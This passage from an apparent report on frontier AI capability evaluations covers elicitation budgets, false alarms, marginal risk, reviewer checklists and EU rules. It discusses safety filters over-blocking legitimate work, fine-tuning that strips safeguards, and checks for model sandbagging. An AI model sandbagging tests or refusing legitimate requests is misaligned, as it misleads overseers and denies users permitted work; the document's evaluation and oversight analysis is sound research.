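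### A trial with 153 novices

Test scores can exaggerate danger too. A model may answer difficult questions about laboratory work but be little help to a beginner doing it. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence than quick tests provide.

In the randomised trial, published in 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from AI models. The success rate was 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without them. The models had done well on written biology tests but did not visibly improve the novices' laboratory results. This is direct evidence that a high test score can overstate how much a model helps in practice, and it raises the likelihood that some of the precautionary ratings of 2025 were false alarms.

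The trial could have missed a substantial benefit from the models because so few people succeeded. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages amount to four successes in one group and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the models' effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate.

The result also applies only to novices using models from mid-2025. A trained biologist might know which of a model's suggestions to trust. Anthropic calls the laboratory evidence ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they finish. A developer could reasonably use the trial to lower its estimate of the danger from those older models, but not to remove safeguards from a newer one.

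### What false alarms cost, and how to reduce the cost

The best records of the drawbacks of caution come from Astra's safeguards. OpenAI concluded that Astra really was Critical, so those safeguards aren't evidence of excess caution. Nobody yet knows which of the biology ratings were false alarms.

OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks that have little to do with security. The company expected the checks to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no figure for legitimate requests that the safeguards stop.

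Even an accurate filter could block many legitimate requests, because attackers are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests come from attackers, and that a filter blocks 95 of these along with 0.5% of the rest. It blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests, which is 98% of everything it blocks. In cybersecurity, blocking legitimate requests can also reduce safety, since some come from people trying to fix the flaws that attackers would use.

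Developers can reduce this burden without removing the filter. OpenAI gives selected testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities and plans to widen that access for defensive work. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, though a task sent through the API stops. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. These arrangements help established security firms more than students or unpaid volunteers, who may find it harder to prove good intentions.

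OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it couldn't rule out Critical. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release, and held back one large training run until 28 August. The attack on Hugging Face caused some of these delays, so it is unclear how much delay the rating alone caused. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the released Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, so the Critical rating did not keep the model from the public.

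For open weights, the same rule can mean no release at all. According to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model might be unable to pass the required safeguard tests once its weights were public, because fine-tuning removes safeguards so easily. A developer that merely can't rule out the danger would then have to keep the model closed. That would lose the benefits of openness Casper and colleagues describe, which are wider research and less concentration of power. Their example is DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

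The main argument for accepting this loss is that a developer can end a delay but can't take back published weights. If M's developer withholds the weights for six months and then finds better evidence of safety, it can still publish them. In the meantime, it can let outside researchers use M under controlled conditions. But waiting is less useful if no better evidence is expected, and an open model loses much of its value as newer ones appear. A developer that delays should therefore specify which test it is waiting for.

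**The expense of testing.** Few public figures exist, but the claim about M suggests the scale. To match the attacker, testers would need $1 million of computing and 260 engineer-weeks. At a hypothetical $4,000 per engineer-week, the total is about $2 million for one model and one kind of harm. A large company can easily afford this, but a university group that wants to publish a model may not be able to. Safeguards also cost money. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 security standard to require 5–10% of its employees to work on security and related tasks.

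A developer can avoid some testing by adding the safeguards without first trying to prove that the model lacks the capability. This is sensible for a model behind an API if the company already runs the same filters on similar models. Anthropic's version 3.1 also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, and that rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary work. These measures don't help much when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model unlike earlier ones.

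If nearly every new model has the same risk rating, an outsider can't use that rating to tell a model that might be slightly dangerous from one that clearly is. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in every category it tracks. According to *ChatGPT Agent*, a blog post about that model's safety tests, ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 and other earlier models, yet OpenAI treated it as High. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating its recent models in general as High in biology, and it then applied its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model.

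Public statements can blur the difference further. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits" High (Fortune, 2026), but the company wrote in its own post that it lacked definitive evidence. Developers could prevent this confusion by publishing the reason for each rating, as OpenAI did when it moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets" for Astra. A higher threshold also helps, as when the Critical threshold separated Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

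A developer has less incentive to investigate a model's capabilities if it has to add the same safeguards whether it is in doubt or certain. M's developer might save $2 million by treating M as above the threshold, and never learn whether M can reach 31% or 71%. Version 2.2 addressed part of this problem by requiring a further test against the next threshold up. That test would matter if M were much more capable than its developer assumed.

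The incentive to test weakly is stronger when the consequences of finding a capability are severe. Every improvement in elicitation then brings the company closer to an expensive pause, and the testers usually work for the company. The burden of proof should discourage weak testing, because a developer that hasn't tested thoroughly can't meet it. But this works only if somebody is willing to reject a weak test, and under version 2.2 the company's own executives made that decision.

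Version 3.1 attaches fewer automatic consequences to the findings. In it, Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to publish what it finds. This makes it easier for the company to admit a danger, but also easier to carry on after admitting it.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Some of these disputes depend on whether a developer measures its model's absolute risk or its marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the risk the model poses, even if other models already allow the same harms. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to what those other models already pose.

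Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was about absolute risk. Version 3.1 also allows marginal arguments, which are arguments that a model adds little to the total risk. Anthropic will still acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk. If the risk from the whole industry is high and a marginal argument helps justify going ahead, the company must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

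Marginal risk is the right measure of what one developer can change by acting alone. In the decision rule, it affects r, the share of the harm that the precaution prevents. Suppose M's developer estimates the loss from withholding M unnecessarily at 10 units and the loss from publishing it wrongly at 200. If no similar model is available, the developer should withhold M when the probability of danger exceeds 10/210, or 4.8%. If a similar model is already public and withholding M would prevent only a quarter of the harm, the threshold rises to 10/60, or 17%. A developer that puts the probability at 6% would withhold M in the first case and publish it in the second.

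The weakness of marginal arguments is that every developer can make one. Suppose the first public model with a certain ability creates a 5% chance of catastrophe each year, and each similar model adds only 0.2 points because attackers need just one. With five such models, the total annual risk is 5.8%. Each developer can truthfully say withdrawing its own model would reduce the risk by only 0.2 points, but if all five withdrew theirs, all of the 5.8% would disappear. A regulator that can bind all five should therefore consider absolute risk, even if a single company has good reason to consider its own contribution.

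The comparison also changes with time. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If that is right, safeguards on a closed model may give defenders less than a year to prepare before attackers can download something similar. That time can still be very useful in cybersecurity, where defenders can use it to find and repair flaws.

A marginal argument requires evidence about both models. OpenAI used one in deciding to publish gpt-oss, but it didn't fine-tune the rival models. M's 31% came after months of elicitation. A public rival that scores 28% as released is probably the stronger model, since M scored only 12% before elicitation. A rival that reaches 28% only after the same amount of work is roughly M's equal. If the rival still scores 15% after that work, publishing M would give attackers something new, and the developer can't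 justify it by pointing to the rival.

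## Reviewing a developer's claim

M's developer wants people to accept its claim, and it also ran the tests behind that claim. An auditor, regulator or outside researcher then has to judge the work. The burden of proof is on the developer, so the reviewer doesn't need to show that M is dangerous, and a question the developer can't answer counts against the claim.

### What to ask for

These requests are ordered roughly from quickest to slowest to check. If the wording is unusable, the reviewer can send the claim back before reading any transcripts.

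1. The exact wording of the claim, including its tasks and threshold. It counts against the claim if the wording covers only a product with its safeguards, or if no test result could prove it false.
2. The actor and the elicitation budget, with the date on which the developer chose them. A label such as "low-skilled" without figures is a bad answer. An actor chosen after the scores came in is worse.
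3. Every version tested, with its score, its refusal rate and how it differs from the final weights. Tests of the released version alone can't support a claim about the weights. A "helpful-only" version with an unknown refusal rate gives only weak support.
4. The effort spent: engineer-weeks, computing, training data, scaffolds, and the attempts and tokens allowed for each task, with the score after each stage. The worst answer is that testers stopped well short of the actor's budget while the score was still rising.
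5. Transcripts of failed runs, and of any successes that the developer dismissed as cheating. It counts against the claim if refusals, broken tools or low token limits caused many of the failures, or if the developer insists on choosing which transcripts the reviewer reads.
6. The upper limit, the safety margin and the evidence for both. If the margin is simply the distance left between the limit and the threshold, the developer has probably worked backwards from the result.
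7. The expiry date and the re-evaluation triggers. The claim fails here if it has no date, or if the margin is likely to run out first. For published weights, the developer also has to explain why M would be safe after that date.

The reviewer may not need to read every transcript. Suppose that faults in the test caused seven of M's 69 failures. A reviewer who reads 20 of the 69 at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the seven, and seeing one would be reason enough to read the rest. The 92% figure does not apply if the developer chooses the sample.

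Some answers are too dangerous to publish, especially in biology. The developer can show them to a reviewer in confidence, and the reviewer can publish a list of what it saw and what the developer withheld. For example, OpenAI didn't share its criteria for High in the gpt-oss review, but readers can at least tell that nobody outside the company has checked them.

### What each level of access allows

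The reviewer's access to the model determines which of the developer's answers it can test for itself.

| Access | What the reviewer can check | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Public, through a website or API | Whether the released model's scores are reproducible, and whether better prompts, scaffolds or more attempts raise them | Abilities behind refusals and filters, and anything that needs training |
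| Helpful-only version | Whether refusals explain the low scores | Gains from training, and any ability that the model lost when the developer removed its refusals |
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Whether the reviewer's own training data raises the score | Training methods that the service doesn't offer, and data that it blocks |
| Full weights | Any training method, direct changes to the weights, and the model's internal activity | Methods that the reviewer doesn't know or can't afford, and those that nobody has invented |

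A reviewer who gets M above 60% within the budget has refuted the claim, even with public access alone. Failing to do so is much weaker evidence for the claim, especially at the top of the table, where a reviewer can only send M requests through an API. That reviewer would have started from 12% and could not have tried the training that an attacker could use.

If the developer screens fine-tuning data for dangerous material, a reviewer with fine-tuning access can't train M on hacking solutions, though a thief who stole the weights could. The reviewer should ask for fine-tuning access to the helpful-only version with the screen switched off. That would cover most of what M's testers did.

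This access would also let the reviewer test the developer's team by hiding an ability in a copy of M, as in a known-answer test, and asking the team to recover it. If the team recovers only half of the ability, its 31% figure for M deserves less trust.

### What published papers can add

A reviewer without special access may look for published studies in which models failed at the dangerous task. In *Frontier Lag*, David Gringras and Misha Salahshoor examined how well such studies represent current AI. They found 18,574 papers, nearly all published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and programming.

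They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150. For each paper, they calculated

gap = (index score of the best model available on the test date) − (index score of the best model in the paper)

The audit's abstract gives a median gap of 10.85 points, but its results section gives 10.45, for the 12,668 papers that the researchers could score. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The audit found the gap was growing by about four points a year.

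The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Most papers don't give a date, so the researchers usually assumed 180 days before publication. Assuming a year lowered the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raised it to 14.84. In the 746 papers that gave a usable test date, the median was 3.52. Those papers may not be typical, but their figure doesn't rely on assumed dates, and it suggests that the headline number may be too high.

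The gap also measures only the choice of model. A paper that tested the best model available with a poor prompt and no tools would have a gap of zero. To find out what papers reported about their set-ups, the researchers examined the full text of 4,766 papers. (In a summary of the audit, Starace attaches the 10.85 to these 4,766, but the gap comes from the larger group.)

| Detail | Share of relevant papers that reported it |
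|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether the model's reasoning mode was on | 21.2% |
| The test date | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied to the model | 1.2% |

Even so, the researchers estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general and not about the model tested.

A language model extracted these data, mostly from titles and abstracts. Two people coded a sample to check the extraction, and the researchers used that sample to correct their estimate for the abstracts. The researchers didn't rerun any study, so the audit doesn't show how many of the reported failures would disappear with a better model or setup.

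The missing details matter more to a reviewer than the exact gap. If a developer cites a paper to show that models can't do something, the reviewer should ask the same questions about versions and effort as for the developer's own tests, but few papers contain enough detail to answer them. The audit proposes a 13-item checklist for future papers and recommends that journals immediately reject any paper that omits basics such as the exact model and its reasoning mode.

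### A second team's attempt

Documents can show that the developer's testers were careful, but not whether they missed a better method. The strongest check is to have a second team try to beat 31%.

The second team should have the attacker's budget and an incentive to raise the score, such as a bonus. It should start without seeing the first team's methods, so it doesn't inherit the same oversights. Later it should receive the best scaffold and training recipe and try to improve them. It also needs its own practice tasks, because tuning M on the 100 held-out tasks would inflate the result.

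Both sides should agree in advance on what each result would mean. If the second team reached 35%, the claim could still be true, but the developer would have to raise its upper limit and explain what its own testers had missed. A score of 60% would refute the claim.

If the second team fails, the value of that result depends on how independent it was. In the earlier example, thorough testing left a 2.4% chance that an attacker could get M to 60%. Suppose a second team would find such a method 70% of the time if one existed. Its failure lowers the chance to

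0.024 × 0.3 / (0.024 × 0.3 + 0.976) = 0.7%

If the second team has the same training and habits as the first, it might find what the first team missed only 20% of the time. The chance then falls only to about 2%, so the developer learns little from the second test.

Outsiders have beaten reported scores by wide margins on ordinary tests, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a commercial coding assistant and with GPT-4 Turbo in the Naptime project. Starace, an independent researcher, also found large differences when comparing scaffolds. The code and settings are public, so others can repeat the comparison.

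None of these results overturned a developer's claim that a model was below a danger threshold, but they are a good argument for a second team because they show that people outside the original group can find large gains. The gains were largest where the first attempt had been basic, so a second team would probably add less to M's score.

A full attempt on M would cost about $2 million, as the first one did. A reviewer with less money can still try for a few weeks, but it has to report how much effort it made. Otherwise, readers may take a brief, failed attempt as confirmation of the limit the developer claimed.

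### What the rules require

**The EU's code of practice.** The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out what evaluators need as well as what they should do. Developers that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches the abilities of the relevant attackers. They also agree to give their evaluation teams:

- suitable access to the model, which may include its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards
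- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods
- enough computing for long runs, parallel runs and repeats
- engineers who can find bugs or refusals that have lowered the scores

These minimums are useful, but they are not enough to support M's claim. Ten people can do 40 engineer-weeks of work in 20 business days, and M's attacker has 260. Under the code, the time should suit the risk and the method, so a reviewer has grounds to ask for more. The code also provides for a helpful-only version only "if it exists". A developer might argue that it has no duty to make one, but it would then struggle to show that it had minimised under-elicitation.

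The code also requires testing by independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer can't find qualified evaluators after a proper search, and the developer must then account for the extra uncertainty. The second applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no known difference or other reason to expect materially more risk.

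This second exception is risky for claims about weights, because two models with equal scores on a quick test can have very different elicitation gaps. Under the code, developers should allow a wide safety margin for this uncertainty. A reviewer should ask how wide the margin was and what evidence supported it.

A regulator gets more information than the public. Developers give the EU's AI Office their unredacted safety framework and a report on each model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that they need to publish only summaries, with "high-level descriptions" of the results and safeguards. A summary could meet that standard and still omit the attacker's budget, the failed runs and the margin. An outside researcher may therefore be unable to complete the review list even when the developer follows the code.

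According to the code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, which is binding. The European Commission can enforce the Act's rules for these models from 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting information, demanding access to a model or recalling it (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Those powers are useful only if the regulator has people who can read transcripts and build scaffolds. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter said the AI Office had too few such people. They supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

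METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy that developers can adapt, has a stricter test of inability. A task counts as "robustly not doable" only if the model fails after the kind of effort that a malicious actor with the full weights might make. That effort could include fine-tuning on harmful tasks, the best available scaffold and any helpful tools.

The template also gives outsiders more power than the EU code does. A company committee and a third-party organisation review the evidence and make the final decision on which capabilities the developer can rule out. Under the EU code, the developer makes that judgement itself, although the regulator can challenge it. The template also calls for a yearly outside audit and for published capability reports, with sensitive details removed. However, it is only an example, and a company that adopts it can fill in its many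 blanks as it likes.

**Industry and government guidance.** The report on capability assessments by the Frontier Model Forum describes what companies commonly do and imposes no duties. It divides assessments into three types:

| Type | What testers do | What the conclusion depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | Compare the model with one already judged safe enough | A sound judgement about the earlier model |
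| Bottleneck | Check whether the model has a skill that experts think attackers lack | The experts being right that attackers need that skill |
| Threat simulation | Have people carry out a safe version of much of an attack, with and without the model | Realistic tasks and enough participants |

Bottleneck assessments are closest to a claim about weights. According to the Forum, they can show that the risk would be low even if the model were widely shared. But that conclusion still requires strong elicitation. The Forum's advice to treat models consistently suits comparisons between models. To estimate the upper limit of one model's capabilities, a reviewer should follow the EU code, which tells evaluators to match the attacker's ability to elicit them.

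The Forum recommends keeping the people who assess a model separate from those who develop it, and checking whether refusals or sandbagging explain a low score. Its report doesn't cover third-party assessments, so it is little help to a reviewer arguing for access. The elicitation protocol from AISI, a government body, is more useful for judging whether individual experiments were sound, but it doesn't establish how much elicitation effort is enough.

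Neither the EU code nor METR's template specifies how much money or labour an attacker has, so a reviewer still has to judge the developer's figures.

### The verdict on M

M's developer has good answers to the first five requests. The claim is specific enough to test, M's score had levelled off by the end of the elicitation, and the testers read every failed transcript. The margin and the expiry date are the problem. The developer has no evidence from its own older models about how much new methods add, and at two points a month, M's limit would reach the threshold before the claim expires. A reviewer should reject the claim as worded. The reviewer could accept a version that expires on 30 June 2027, when the limit would be 53%, if the weights stay secure and a second team has tried and failed to get far beyond 31%. Neither version would justify publishing M, because attackers could keep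 improving their copies after the claim had expired.
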